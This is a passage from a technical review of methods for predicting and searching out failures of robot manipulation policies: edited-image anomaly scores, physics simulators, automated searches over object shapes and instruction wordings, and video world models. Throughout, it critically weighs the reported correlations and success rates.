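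A misplaced threshold may be part of the explanation. The team measured each nominal success rate of 65% in only 30 trials, so either rate could be off by about 17 points. An error in R_nom moves the threshold, which shifts all twelve predictions in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel out.

The average errors are also hard to judge because Majumdar and colleagues report no simple method to compare them with. If the twelve real success rates were spread evenly from 10% to 65%, for example, a tester who predicted half the nominal rate for every factor would have an average error of about 0.15. That is worse than RoboART's result for the hybrid policy and better than its result for the plain one. Such a rule could not rank the factors, so the rank correlations are better evidence for RoboART than the average errors are. It would be useful to compare RoboART's rankings with those of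 experienced engineers, or with rankings from the same calculation using a general image model's embedding instead of the policy's own.

### Unfamiliar images and failed trials

The conformal guarantee limits how often RoboART flags nominal images. It does not guarantee that the policy fails on flagged images or succeeds on the rest. The share of unflagged nominal images matches the nominal success rate because of how the threshold is chosen. Any score, even random numbers, would produce this match, but random numbers would also predict a success rate of about 65% for every changed condition.

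Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, reports an extreme case of failures that have little to do with unfamiliar images. Cowling trained several kinds of policy to pick up a ball with a low-cost arm. One diffusion policy succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials, mostly because the arm never left its resting position. In the demonstrations, the arm had stayed still briefly before the operator began to move it. When Cowling removed those idle moments from the training data, success in matched comparisons rose from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70. Given a nominal success rate of 3 in 110 and 100 held-out images, RoboART would set its threshold at the third-smallest score and flag about 97% of ordinary images as anomalous. That share would match the policy's overall failure rate, even though anomalous images were not the main cause of the failures.

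The same study found that training runs on identical data can produce policies that behave very differently. Four versions of the SmolVLA policy, trained on the same 200 demonstrations, had ten trials each and began moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of them. Their errors in predicting a demonstrator's movements on held-out recordings differed by only about 1%. A tester therefore needs to measure R_nom on the checkpoint being tested rather than reuse the value from a similar one.

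Distance from the training data does seem to predict success somewhat. Across ten ball positions, Cowling found that success tended to be lower the farther the ball was from its nearest position in the training data. The rank correlation was −0.63, with a p-value of 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. This was physical distance on the board, not distance between embeddings.

A policy can also succeed in an unfamiliar scene or fail in a familiar one. Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) give this as a reason in *RoboMD* for training their predictor on both successes and failures. They run the policy in a limited set of varied conditions and label each run as a success or failure. They train a network to give conditions with the same outcome similar embeddings. A second program searches the embedding space for likely failures, including in untested conditions.

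On 21 unseen variations in simulation, RoboMD's accuracy was between 61% and 80%, depending on the task and policy. On a real robot, it correctly ranked four objects, one of them unseen, by how often they caused failure. A random ranking would be correct one time in 24. The method does not rely on the assumption that unfamiliar conditions are dangerous, but it needs labelled runs that include failures under changed conditions. Collecting these on a physical robot would require the trials that RoboART is meant to avoid.

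Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) used almost the same threshold rule for models that classify images and text in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, but with the model's confidence as the score instead of a distance. They set a threshold so that the share of familiar examples above it matched the model's accuracy on those examples, then used the share of new examples above the same threshold as the predicted accuracy on the new data. Their estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods, though every method for predicting accuracy on new data needs some assumptions.

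But Garg and colleagues also proved that no such method works for every kind of change, because identical images can go with different outcomes. Suppose two kitchens look the same in a robot's camera images, but the cans in one are empty and those in the other are full and too heavy to grip. Any method that uses only the images must make the same prediction for both kitchens, so it must be wrong about at least one. RoboART works to the extent that failures come from unfamiliar appearance.

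### The check with real images

RoboART's predictions can be wrong because the edited images are unrealistic or because unfamiliarity predicts failure poorly. To separate these two sources of error, Majumdar and colleagues repeated the calculation with real images from the start of their physical trials in the changed conditions.

| | Hybrid policy | Plain diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, edited images | 0.8 | 0.7 |
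| Rank correlation, real images | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average error, edited images | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Average error, real images | 0.20 | 0.21 |

For the hybrid policy, using real images instead of edited ones doubled the average prediction error, which suggests that unrealistic editing was not the main problem. Majumdar and colleagues point out that they had only about 20 real images per factor, compared with 100 edited ones. The smaller sample explains part of the increase, but by the calculation above, it would raise the expected error only from about 0.10 to 0.13. The anomaly score itself therefore seems to be a substantial source of error. The hybrid policy's good result with edited images may be partly due to luck, or to mistakes in the edits that happened to offset mistakes in the score.

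The plain policy's result with real images also needed an adjustment. With the threshold set for a nominal success rate of 65%, RoboART flagged most images in the changed conditions. The team judged this too strict and recalculated the threshold as if the rate were 80%, which moved it from the 47th smallest score to the 57th among the 70 held-out images. They suggest that the small number of images and the size of the embedding caused the problem. A tester who did not already know how the policy performed could not tell whether a long list of flagged images meant a bad threshold or a fragile policy.

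### Retraining on the predicted weak conditions

Majumdar and colleagues next used RoboART's ranking to choose which new training data to collect. RoboART had predicted that blue light, the changed table height and a blue background would hurt the hybrid policy most. They collected about an hour of new data, or around 100 demonstrations, in each condition and trained the policy further. Four-fifths of each training batch came from the original data and one-fifth from the new demonstrations.

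Success in the three conditions rose to between two and seven times its earlier level. Multiples can make a gain look large when the starting success rate is low, and a sevenfold gain is possible only from a rate of 14% or less. Success also rose by two to five times under other colours of light and background, although the team had collected no new data for them. It improved in nominal conditions too.

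These gains show that the new data helped, but not that RoboART's choice of conditions was responsible. The team did not train a comparison policy on three hours of data from randomly chosen conditions. Since performance also improved in conditions without new data, almost any additional variety might have helped. The improvement in nominal conditions could also come partly from the extra training.

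In *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025), Zha, Badithela and colleagues, again including Majumdar, tested the choice of conditions more directly. In five simulated tasks, they compared several ways of choosing which factor to vary in new demonstrations. Using all the new demonstrations for the factor with the lowest measured success rate gave an average success rate of 50.8% with 20 demonstrations, compared with 48.1% for spreading them equally over all the factors. With 100, the figures were 58.5% and 55.4%.

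More data does not always help most in the condition where a policy does worst. In one task, pulling a cube with a tool, concentrating on the worst factor led to 62.5% success after 100 demonstrations, while spreading the demonstrations equally led to 78.5%. The concentrating strategy used measured success rates, so even a perfect prediction of the worst condition would not have improved it.

Zha and colleagues instead estimate how quickly each factor's data improves the policy. They train several versions with different amounts of data for a factor, or a pair of factors, and fit the curve

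success rate = 1 − a · Nᵇ

where N is the total number of demonstrations, a is positive and b is negative. They then collect more data wherever the curve is expected to rise fastest. This raised the averages to 54.9% and 66.9%.

Measuring every point on these curves takes many trials, so the team also tried replacing success rates with the similarity between embeddings, much as in RoboART. They used unedited images of the starting scene in the new conditions, so they had to set up each scene but not run the policy in it. This version averaged 63.2% success with 20 new demonstrations and 66.9% with 100 over the three simulated tasks for which they report it. Curves built from measured success gave 61.3% and 68.6% on the same tasks, and spreading the demonstrations equally gave 52.5% and 64.1%. However, the embedding version did worse than equal spreading on the cube-pulling task with 100 demonstrations.

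This study is the best evidence so far that policy embeddings can guide data collection, and it extends the idea to a vision-language-action model, π0, on a real robot. In two of three tasks, the embedding measure picked the same pair of factors as the real success rates did. With only three pairs to choose from, random picks would be right in both of those tasks one time in nine. The result also depended on the choice of embedding. The model's attention weights, which record how strongly it draws on each part of its input, identified the most useful pair in those two tasks, while an early version of its planned movement identified only the least useful pair. The real-robot tests left out table height because it was hard to change.

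Selecting failures also helped in the *RoboMD* experiments. Sagar and colleagues raised a simulated policy's score from 67.9% to 92.8% by training it further on the failures their method ranked highest. Training on all the known failures used nearly seven times as much data but reached only 85.5%.

An image editor can also supply the new training data. *ReShoot* (2026) describes a method that changes the appearance of recorded demonstrations but keeps the original movements. A policy trained only on the real recordings failed all 40 physical trials across four tasks with objects in new colours. After training on the edited demonstrations as well, it succeeded in 47.5%. In a separate test on another robot under the original instruction, success was 70% without the edited data and 50% with it. With 20 trials each, that difference could easily be due to chance, but a tester should still check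 that fixing one condition has not made the policy worse in another.

### Shadows, cameras and hidden changes

Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their edits are not fully realistic. When Imagen colours the light in a scene, it leaves the shadows unchanged, whereas a real lamp would alter them. The researchers expect commercial investment in image editing to make such edits more realistic.

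Coloured light may be one of the easier cases. *Physically-based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports 1,000 physical trials of policies trained on artificially relit demonstrations. The tests covered red, green and blue light, dim light, a blue highlight on part of the scene, and strong shadows from the side. Images from the relighting model IC-Light helped more with the pure colours than with the everyday conditions. The experiment used relit images for training, not prediction, but it suggests that accurate predictions for blue light may not carry over to a desk lamp or a sunny window.

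Robots with several cameras present another difficulty because RoboART edits the overhead and wrist images separately. A trash can may therefore have a different shape or position in each image. The mismatch could be more unfamiliar to a policy that combines the two views than a real trash can would be. Majumdar and colleagues suggest editing a 3D model of the scene and generating every camera view from it. Google DeepMind's later system, described in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, generates matching views for the other cameras before simulating a complete run.

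RoboART also uses only the start of each episode, so it doesn't account for anything that happens after the arm moves. Under a side lamp, for example, the arm might cast a shadow over the object just before the grasp. Majumdar and colleagues propose editing images from several moments in each episode. They also suggest trying other anomaly detectors, since theirs is deliberately simple.

Even with better image editing, RoboART would miss changes that a camera cannot see. A heavier object, a slippery surface or a worn gripper can make a policy fail while the first image looks normal, so RoboART would predict no drop in performance. For these factors, Majumdar and colleagues recommend physics simulation, where an object's mass can be changed directly but realistic camera images are hard to produce.

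Calculating RoboART's score also requires access to the policy's embeddings. A laboratory can extract these from its own model, but a company that offers a general language model over the internet usually doesn't release them. A tester of such a model could not calculate the score, although the edited images might still be useful as inputs for observing how the model's first movements change.

### Choosing which factors to try

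RoboART would reveal failures like those that Liu and colleagues caused with mirrors only if the tester had put mirrors on the list. Another policy's weaknesses are a poor guide to what the list should include. Coloured lighting and backgrounds moderately harmed the hybrid grasping policy, but the general-purpose policies in *RoboLab* kept simulated success rates of 90% to 100% under shadows, changes in colour temperature and 500-fold changes in brightness. Varying the background and table texture lowered their success by less than 5%.

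Majumdar and colleagues suggest that testers work in rounds, starting with a broad list of factors and then adding ones similar to those RoboART predicts to be harmful. If RoboART flagged blue light, the next round might include purple light and weaker shades of blue. Each addition needs only a prompt and some computing time, so a tester could try hundreds. The same approach could cover combinations, such as blue light with a raised table, but the published test changed one factor at a time, so the accuracy of predictions for combined changes is unknown.

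Longer lists also produce more false alarms, for the same reason that the worst of twelve measured success rates tends to be too low.

Software can also propose the conditions to test. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) describes a search that varies features such as object and camera positions to find environments where a policy often fails. The search uses the policy's embeddings to keep these environments varied, so that it does not return many versions of one weakness. It measures failure by running the policy in every proposed environment.

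## Searching for failures in a physics simulator

A physics simulator lets a tester run a policy through a whole task without a robot. It calculates the motion and contact of modelled objects in hundreds of small time steps per simulated second, and draws the images the robot's cameras would record. The policy receives those images and returns commands that move a modelled arm. Unlike edited photographs, a simulated run can include a heavier can or a more slippery surface, and can reveal a failure halfway through the task.

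Simulated runs also take less time. On one consumer graphics card, the SIMPLER scenes of Li and colleagues run about seven times faster than a real robot. At that speed, 3,000 runs of 40 simulated seconds each would take under five hours, plus the time the policy needs to compute its movements. A program can therefore try hundreds of conditions and keep those that cause failures. The results are useful only if the simulated scene resembles the real one in the ways that affect the policy.

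### Rebuilding a real scene

The tester first needs 3D models of the objects. Li and colleagues took models of common objects, such as cans and apples, from a public library, and scanned rarer objects or reconstructed them from a photograph. They then built a simplified copy of each object from convex pieces (solids without hollows), which the simulator uses to compute contact. Objects with moving parts took the most work. A person had to model a cabinet by hand, including how each drawer slides.

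The simulator's mass and friction values were mostly educated guesses. The team looked up the usual density of each material and chose friction values to match. Varying the mass of a can and the friction of the gripper and drawers within plausible ranges changed success rates by up to 15%, but the simulator still ranked the policies well.

Robot control needs more care, because the same command has to move the simulated arm as it moves the real one. A typical controller drives each joint with a torque

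τ = K_p(q_target − q) − K_d·v

where q is the joint's angle, v its speed, K_p the stiffness and K_d the damping. Li and colleagues replayed commands from recorded demonstrations in the simulator and measured how far the simulated gripper strayed from the recorded path:

loss = average of ‖xₜ − x′ₜ‖ + average rotation error

Here xₜ is the real gripper's position at time t and x′ₜ the simulated one's. A program then adjusted the stiffness and damping to make the loss small. With values copied from the real controller, the simulated arm missed a can that the real arm had picked up, but after tuning it picked up the can. Poor tuning also led to worse rankings of policies. On the can task, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) was 0.031 with the tuned values, and 0.070 and 0.100 with two less accurate settings.

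To make the simulation look like the real scene, the team placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated arm and objects. They also projected photographs of real surfaces onto the objects and recoloured the arm. In drawer tasks with three policies, these steps together cut the average gap between real and simulated success rates from 27 percentage points to 14. When the team used a real background and a realistic drawer but left the arm untuned, the gap was 25 points and MMRV was worse than with no matching. Li and colleagues suspect that policies perform poorly when parts of a scene do not match each other.

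Newer systems automate much of this work. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) builds simulated scenes from robot videos and reports tests of four vision-language-action models in 100 such scenes and hundreds of variations. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a process that prepares 3D objects and tests each one before release. A simulated robot grasps, carries and lets go of the rigid objects, and moves the jointed ones through their range of motion. The collection has 12,485 rigid objects and only 670 with joints.

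Cloth, liquids and cables remain hard to simulate. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid can, but a cloth can bend at every point. Zhou and colleagues could not recreate their cloth-folding task because the simulator behind SIMPLER did not support soft objects. Fine contact is also difficult. When a plug has a fraction of a millimetre of clearance, a small error in shape or friction determines whether it slides in or jams. X Square Robot also warns that the controller settings that best reproduce an arm's path may not be the best ones for tasks with a lot of contact, where the outcome depends on unrecorded forces.

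### How well SIMPLER ranked real policies

Li and colleagues compared six checkpoints on three groups of tasks: picking up a can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing a drawer. The Pearson correlations between real and simulated success were 0.98, 0.86 and 0.94, an average of 0.92. The policy's error in predicting a demonstrator's movements, which takes fewer resources to measure, had an average correlation of only 0.31 with real success.

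The six checkpoints were fairly easy to rank, since three of them came from one policy, RT-1, at the start of training, 15% of the way through and at the end. A simulator that can distinguish a policy at the start of training from a finished one may not be able to distinguish two good policies.

The team also tested whether SIMPLER could predict the effect of changed conditions, which is closer to a search for weaknesses. They ran two versions of RT-1 with changes to the background, lighting, distracting objects, table texture and camera position. Camera position and table texture had large effects in simulation and on the real robot, while lighting and distracting objects had little effect. Unfamiliar plain table colours lowered success by 4% on average on the real robot and 2% in simulation. Patterned tables lowered it by 25% and 24%, respectively.

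A flaw in the simulated scenes exposed a factor few testers would have thought to list, the colour of the robot's arm. A policy called Octo-Base never succeeded when the simulated arm had its original colouring, but succeeded in 29.3% of runs with one of the corrected versions. Another policy, RT-1-X, was much less sensitive to the arm's appearance. These results predicted that changing the real arm's appearance would reduce Octo-Base's performance more than RT-1-X's, and it did when Li and colleagues wrapped the arm in gift paper.

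### AutoEval's check of SIMPLER

Zhou and colleagues also ran each of the six policies from their AutoEval study 50 times per task in SIMPLER. They used an existing SIMPLER scene for the sink and built a new one for the drawer, following the published guide. The table gives the correlation for each task, calculated from their counts, and the policy with the largest gap.

| Task | Correlation over six policies | Policy with the largest gap | Real successes | Simulated successes |
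|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 0.94 | Open π0 | 24 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Close the drawer | 0.27 | OpenVLA | 46 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Put the eggplant in the sink | 0.85 | Open π0 | 47 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 0.13 | Open π0 | 7 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

Zhou and colleagues single out Open π0's result on the sink task, where it succeeded in 94% of real trials and 12% of simulated ones. It still ranked first in simulation because the other policies did even worse. The simulated ranking was less accurate on the other eggplant task. MiniVLA put the eggplant in the basket in 38 of 50 real trials and Open π0 in 7, but in simulation the figures were 10 and 45, so anyone choosing between the two from the simulated results would have picked the wrong one.

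An error that is the same for every policy does not affect a ranking. If the simulated success rate of policy i is

Sᵢ = Rᵢ + eᵢ

where Rᵢ is its real rate and eᵢ the simulator's error, and every policy loses 20 points, then the order stays the same. The order of policies A and B reverses when e_B − e_A is larger than A's real lead, R_A − R_B. On the basket task, MiniVLA's real lead was 62 points. The simulator's error was −56 points for MiniVLA and +76 for Open π0, a difference of 132.

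Running more simulations reduces the effect of chance but not eᵢ. A tester also cannot assume that similar policies have similar errors. Octo-Base and RT-1-X trained on the same collection of robot data but reacted very differently to the colour of the arm. The same problem arises when a tester ranks conditions for one policy. If blue light looks less realistic in the simulator than red light, blue light may seem more harmful than it is.

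### Searching for object shapes that cause failure

Testers can list lighting colours and table heights, but an object's shape can vary in endless ways. Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, automated the search for shapes that make a policy fail. Their program looks for the change θ to an object M that solves

minimise J(π, D_θ(M)), with D_θ(M) in G(M)

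where D_θ(M) is the deformed object, J is policy π's simulated success on it, and G(M) is the set of deformations that still look like a plausible version of the object.

The program represents an object as a mesh of small triangles. Some corners serve as handles, which the program moves, and others as anchors, which stay in place. Each triangle has a 3 × 3 matrix that describes how it stretches and turns. The program adjusts these matrices to bring the handles close to their targets while keeping the triangles joined, so the parts between the handles and anchors bend smoothly. One deformation takes about 22 seconds on a graphics card.

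The choice of handles determines which shapes the search can reach. Goel and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o four views of each object, marked with numbered points. The model proposed groups of handles and ranked them by how plausible the new shapes would look and how likely those shapes were to cause failure. It did poorly on some industrial parts, such as USB connectors, so a person can choose the handles instead.

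The search itself cannot use gradients, which would show how to move each handle to lower the success rate, because it does not assume that the simulator can supply them. It relies on trial and selection instead:

1. The program creates a set of random deformations.
2. In each one, it shifts a random subset of the handles by random amounts.
3. It runs the policy on every deformed object in many simulated scenes at once, with different starting positions.
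4. It keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates, copies them to refill the set, and returns to step 2.

Changing only some of the handles preserves what already works in a promising shape. Early rounds explore widely, and later ones make small adjustments.

Goel and colleagues tried this on a program that plans grasps, a policy that opens drawers and two that insert plugs. One of the plug policies receives exact positions, and the other starts from a 3D scan. The table shows the drop in success rate as a percentage of the original rate, so a 75% drop would take it from 80% to 20%. The last column comes from searches that also limited how far the handles could move on average.

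| Task | Handles chosen by GPT-4o | Handles chosen by a person | With limited movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping 22 household objects | 76% | 63% | 58% |
| Opening a drawer | 62% | 99% | 45% |
| Inserting a plug, using positions | 67% | 74% | 61% |
| Inserting a plug, using a 3D scan | 78% | 72% | 43% |

In the grasping test, even a simpler search that used randomly chosen handles and random movements produced a 63% drop. The full method found worse shapes sooner, but the grasping program was evidently fragile enough for a crude search to expose its weaknesses.

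The team then printed four of the shapes in plastic and tested them on real arms, with 40 trials for each deformed plug and 20 for each household object.

| Object | Real success, original shape | Real success, deformed shape |
|---|---|---|
| Plug, first deformation | 90% | 22.5% |
| Plug, second deformation | 90% | 55% |
| Mustard bottle | 80% | 30% |
| Screwdriver | 90% | 35% |

In simulation, the policy had succeeded with the two deformed plugs in 25% and 45% of runs, so the real results matched these rates about as closely as 40 trials can show. Further training in simulation raised real success to 90% on the first plug and 82.5% on the second. This is also evidence that the policy's weakness caused the failures, because no policy could have inserted plugs that did not fit the socket. Training on the first deformed plug slightly reduced simulated success on the original plug, from 96%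 to 87.5%.

Four shapes are a small sample, and Goel and colleagues caution that results may not carry over to the real world for every task and object. The method also finds bad cases without estimating how common they are, so a 30% success rate on the worst mustard bottle it can find does not mean that the robot will drop most bottles in a shop.

### Searching for instructions that cause failure

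A policy that takes written instructions can fail because of their wording. Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, used GPT-4o to search for such wordings. GPT-4o receives a picture of the scene and a short name for the task, and writes several instructions that a user might give. The policy attempts each one in simulation. GPT-4o then receives the instructions that the policy failed to carry out, as examples, and writes more.

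The search also needs variety, or it could return one awkward phrase in many forms. In terms of the policy's success R on each instruction cᵢ, the aim is to

minimise Σ R(π, cᵢ) − diversity(c₁, …, c_N)

over instructions that the robot could carry out in that scene. In practice, GPT-4o writes five sets of instructions each time, and the program keeps the set whose members differ most in meaning.

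On the CALVIN benchmark, a policy called 3D-Diffuser succeeded in 90% of runs with the original instructions and 53% with the generated ones. On another benchmark, RLBench, its success rate fell from 79% to 3%. Karnik and colleagues suggest that RLBench's original instructions varied too little to teach the policy much about language. In SIMPLER, OpenVLA picked up a can in 76% of runs with the standard instruction and 30.8% with the generated ones.

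Even when GPT-4o simply reworded CALVIN's instructions, 3D-Diffuser succeeded only about 67% of the time. It never opened a drawer when told to "grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself", and it seldom turned off a light when told to "suppress its glow". A second policy, GR-1, also failed on many of the instructions that 3D-Diffuser failed on, although the search had not used GR-1's results.

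Faulty instructions probably caused some of the recorded failures. In one task, the robot has to push an object into a drawer, but a low-scoring instruction tells it only to identify the drawer and open it fully. A policy that followed this instruction would fail the task. Testers should therefore read the lowest-scoring instructions before attributing the failures to the policy.

The tests also revealed unsafe behaviour without putting anything at risk. When told to rotate a blue object by 10 degrees and keep it in place, the simulated robot knocked objects off the table. Filtering out dangerous instructions would not have prevented this, because the instruction was harmless. Karnik and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation, so nobody knows how closely the drops in performance match those on a real robot. Errors in the simulated physics may matter less here than in a search over shapes,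 because the robot was tested on the old and new instructions in the same scenes.

### When the search finds the simulator's mistakes

A search for low success rates in simulation cannot distinguish weaknesses in the policy from errors in the simulator. The simulated success rate is the real rate plus the simulator's error, so it can be low because the policy often fails or because the simulator underestimates its success. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a search over tasks would have reported closing a drawer as one of OpenVLA's worst weaknesses, although OpenVLA closed the real drawer in 92% of trials.

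Suppose a search covers 1,000 conditions. The policy would fail on the real robot in 10 of them, and the simulator wrongly produces failures in 50 others. A search that finds every simulated failure returns 60 conditions, of which five in six are false alarms. A less thorough search would return fewer false alarms but would also miss some real failures.

A search can run into many simulator flaws. For example, a fast object may pass through a thin one between two time steps. X Square Robot counters this with a collision check that covers the movement between steps. A simplified contact shape may also fill in a hollow that the real gripper could reach. Policies can exploit such flaws too, and Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which robots that learned to navigate in simulation did so.

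Testers have several ways to remove false alarms:

- They can restrict the search to plausible changes, as Goel and colleagues did by limiting how far the handles could move.
- They can run the policy in the ordinary simulated scene first. If it does much worse there than on the real robot, they need to repair the scene before searching it.
- They can vary friction, mass and other uncertain values, and keep only the failures that persist.
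- They can repeat the test in a second simulator. Li and colleagues did this for two groups of tasks and again found good agreement with real results. However, two simulators that share a faulty 3D model may produce the same false failure.
- They can watch recordings of the failed runs and look for impossible movements.

Chance also produces false alarms, because the lowest of many measured success rates tends to be below the true rate for that shape. Measuring success again on the selected shapes with new runs corrects this and takes little extra effort.

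Physical trials are the strongest check on failures found in simulation. If success really falls from 90% to 25%, about a dozen trials in each condition will usually show the drop. But physical trials of the reported failures cannot uncover weaknesses that don't appear in the simulator. Open π0 put the eggplant in the basket in 90% of simulated runs and 14% of real ones, so a search for simulated failures would have missed that task. To find such cases, a tester also has to run some physical trials in conditions where the policy did well in simulation.

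### Simulators in 2026

X Square Robot released X2Real, a benchmark of 44 simulated tasks, in October 2026. 高 (2026), in *自变量发布 X2Real 仿真评测基准*, reported that success rates in X2Real had a correlation of 0.96 with those on real robots, and that partial-credit scores had a correlation of 0.99. The company's technical report shows that both figures come from tests of one policy, Wall-OSS-0.5, on five general tasks, such as putting fruit in a basket. Including three tasks that need more precision lowered the correlations to 0.74 and 0.84.

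With five tasks, a correlation of 0.96 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to nearly 1. With eight tasks, a correlation of 0.74 has an interval of about 0.1 to 0.95. Each correlation also compares tasks for a single policy, so neither is evidence that X2Real can rank policies.

One of the precision tasks was to put a pair of glasses on a shelf. Wall-OSS-0.5 succeeded in 70% of real trials and in none of the simulated ones. When it misplaced the glasses in simulation, their legs could fold, and the policy could not handle folded glasses. With a spoon, it succeeded in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones, but the real robot picked up the spoon at the first attempt, while one typical simulated run took about ten attempts. X Square Robot concludes that the policy can make up for the simulator's errors by trying again, unless a failed attempt makes the scene harder.

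X2Real also varies the lighting, objects, cameras and table height. All four policies tested did worse in unfamiliar scenes, and the best fell from 53.9% to 34.3%. The company compared simulated and real success only in a copy of one green-walled test booth, so the correlations do not show whether real robots would lose as much in unfamiliar scenes.

A simulated benchmark can also mislead if developers tune their policies to its scenes. X Square Robot collects its training demonstrations in the simulated green booth and generates new combinations of objects and layouts for the tests. The new combinations make the tests harder to memorise, but a policy trained on simulated demonstrations may still learn behaviour that works only in that simulator.

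Other companies are trying to build realistic scenes faster. NVIDIA's *SimFoundry* combines a reconstructed 3D background with separate models of the objects, and NVIDIA reports an average correlation of 0.911 with real results. In one comparison, the DreamZero policy succeeded in 16% of real trials and 28% of simulated ones, so a tester still could not treat the simulated success rate as the real one.

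World Labs, which develops models that generate 3D scenes, acquired the simulation company SceniX in July 2026. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes how SceniX records a real robot, its surroundings and demonstrations of a task, then rebuilds them as a simulation that can vary the objects, clutter, physics and camera position. In one example, a simulated and a real two-armed robot follow the same recorded commands to pack a box, and the objects' movements closely match. Replaying commands tests the physics but not how the policy reacts to simulated images, because the commands don't depend on what the cameras show. World Labs also says that its simulated tests predict which policies will do better on real robots and where they will fail. Predicting where policies will fail matters more when searching for weak conditions, and a high correlation between their average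 success rates in simulation and on real robots would not be enough to show that the tests can do this.

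## Running the policy inside a video world model

A physics simulator can only include objects that somebody has modelled, and cloth, liquids and people are hard to model. A video world model learns from recordings to predict what a robot's cameras will show after each movement. During a test, it generates new camera images as the policy acts. A tester can start it from one set of camera images, real or edited, without building 3D models.

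Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, a survey, write such a model as a probability distribution:

p(v₁, …, v_H | o, a₁, …, a_H, l)

Here o is the current observation, a₁ to a_H are the robot's next H actions, l is the instruction and v₁ to v_H are the images that follow. The images have to depend on the actions. If the gripper closes beside a cup and the video shows the cup rising anyway, the video may look realistic, but the tester will record a success for a grasp that would have failed on a real robot.

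### How the loop works

A test inside a world model goes through these steps:

1. The policy receives the starting images, the instruction and usually the positions of the robot's joints.
2. It outputs a short sequence of movements. Google DeepMind's policies output one second of movement at a time, at 50 commands per second.
3. The world model takes those movements and generates the images that the cameras would record.
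4. The policy receives the newest generated images and chooses its next movements, and the cycle repeats until the run ends.
5. A person or another model watches the video and scores it.

Some tests leave out the fourth step. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a model that generates a video from the first image and a complete list of a policy's actions. Across six policies with 90 sessions each, its predicted success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.983. But the policies never had to react to a generated image, so this result is weak evidence about the full loop. If the actions have to come from real runs, the method also saves no physical trials.

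The video model needs the actions in a form it can use, and a list of joint angles has no obvious relation to pixels. *PiL-World* (Ma, Su et al., 2026) calculates where each command would put the grippers, projects those points into the view of the robot's head camera, and draws markers there. The size of a marker shows how far the gripper is open. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) compares several ways of supplying the actions to one video model. The model's score for following the correct arm path was 0.158 without any action input, 0.162 when the actions were fed in through its attention layers, and 0.353 when they were turned into images aligned with the video and stacked directly onto the video data.

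The test program also has to supply the joint positions, since there is no real arm to measure. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calculates them by adding up the policy's velocity commands, which assumes that the arm always goes where the policy sends it. A real arm pressing on a table would stop at the surface, but the calculated position would continue through it. This kind of test is therefore unlikely to reveal overloaded motors like those that interrupted AutoEval's trials.

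The images for a robot's cameras must also be consistent with each other, which RoboART could not ensure because it edited them separately. The DeepMind system joins four views (from above, from the side and from each wrist) into one tiled picture and generates them together. *RoboWorld* does the same with three views. The wrist view is the hardest to generate because the camera moves quickly and is close to the point of contact.

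### How small errors build up

Each generated image becomes part of the input for the next, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the run. Suppose that each second of video has a probability h of containing an error that changes the outcome. The chance that a run of m seconds contains no such error is

(1 − h)ᵐ

With h = 2%, that is 85% for eight seconds, 55% for thirty seconds and 30% for a minute. Real models probably do worse, because h tends to rise as the input images deteriorate. Ma, Wang and colleagues found that several general-purpose video models produced plausible segments at first, but over 40 seconds the viewpoint drifted and objects lost their identity.

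Part of the problem is that a model usually learns to predict the next image from real earlier images, but during a test it has to work from its own output. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) add a little noise to the earlier images during training so that the model learns to tolerate imperfect ones.

Training the model entirely on its own output causes a different problem. Suppose an operator closed the gripper on a cup, but the generated video shows the cup 2 cm to the left. The recording still shows a successful grasp, so the model learns that closing the gripper beside a cup picks it up. Jeon and colleagues therefore mix the two approaches, so that the model works from its own partly cleaned-up version of noisy real images in some training steps and from the noisy real images themselves in others.

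The mixed method was tested on a small set of recordings of a robot pushing objects. Beyond the length used in training, its generated images differed from the real ones by 0.077, compared with 0.106 for training on real images and 0.108 for training on the model's own output. Removing the steps that used real data from the mixed method raised the difference to 0.333.

A memory of recent images also helps. *PiL-World* keeps images from five earlier moments for every camera, and removing them made the visual error 2.5 to 3.3 times as large.

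### Google DeepMind's Veo study

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, published in December 2025, compares generated runs with more than 1,600 physical trials. The team started from Veo 2, a model that generates video from text, and trained it further on recordings of robots doing many tasks. The resulting model takes the current images and a sequence of future robot poses, and generates the images that should follow.

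The policies were eight versions of a vision-language-action model running on a two-armed robot. The five tasks included putting grapes into a particular compartment of a box. The team varied the positions of the objects, the distracting objects nearby and the backdrop. It also reworded, misspelled and translated the instructions, and made them more or less specific. This gave 80 combinations of scene and instruction.

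For each combination, the team ran the policy on the real robot and in the world model, starting from the same images. The generated runs lasted eight seconds, and people scored them as successes or failures. The world model ranked the eight checkpoints accurately, and predicted and real success rates had a strong linear correlation.

If each checkpoint had one physical trial per combination, its real success rate was estimated from 80 trials. For a rate near 50%, that leaves an uncertainty of about 11 percentage points either way. The study can therefore show that the world model separates clearly better checkpoints from worse ones, but not that it can rank checkpoints a few points apart.

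The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, so a tester could use them to choose between checkpoints but not to tell whether a policy succeeds 90% of the time.

### Changed backgrounds, distractors and objects

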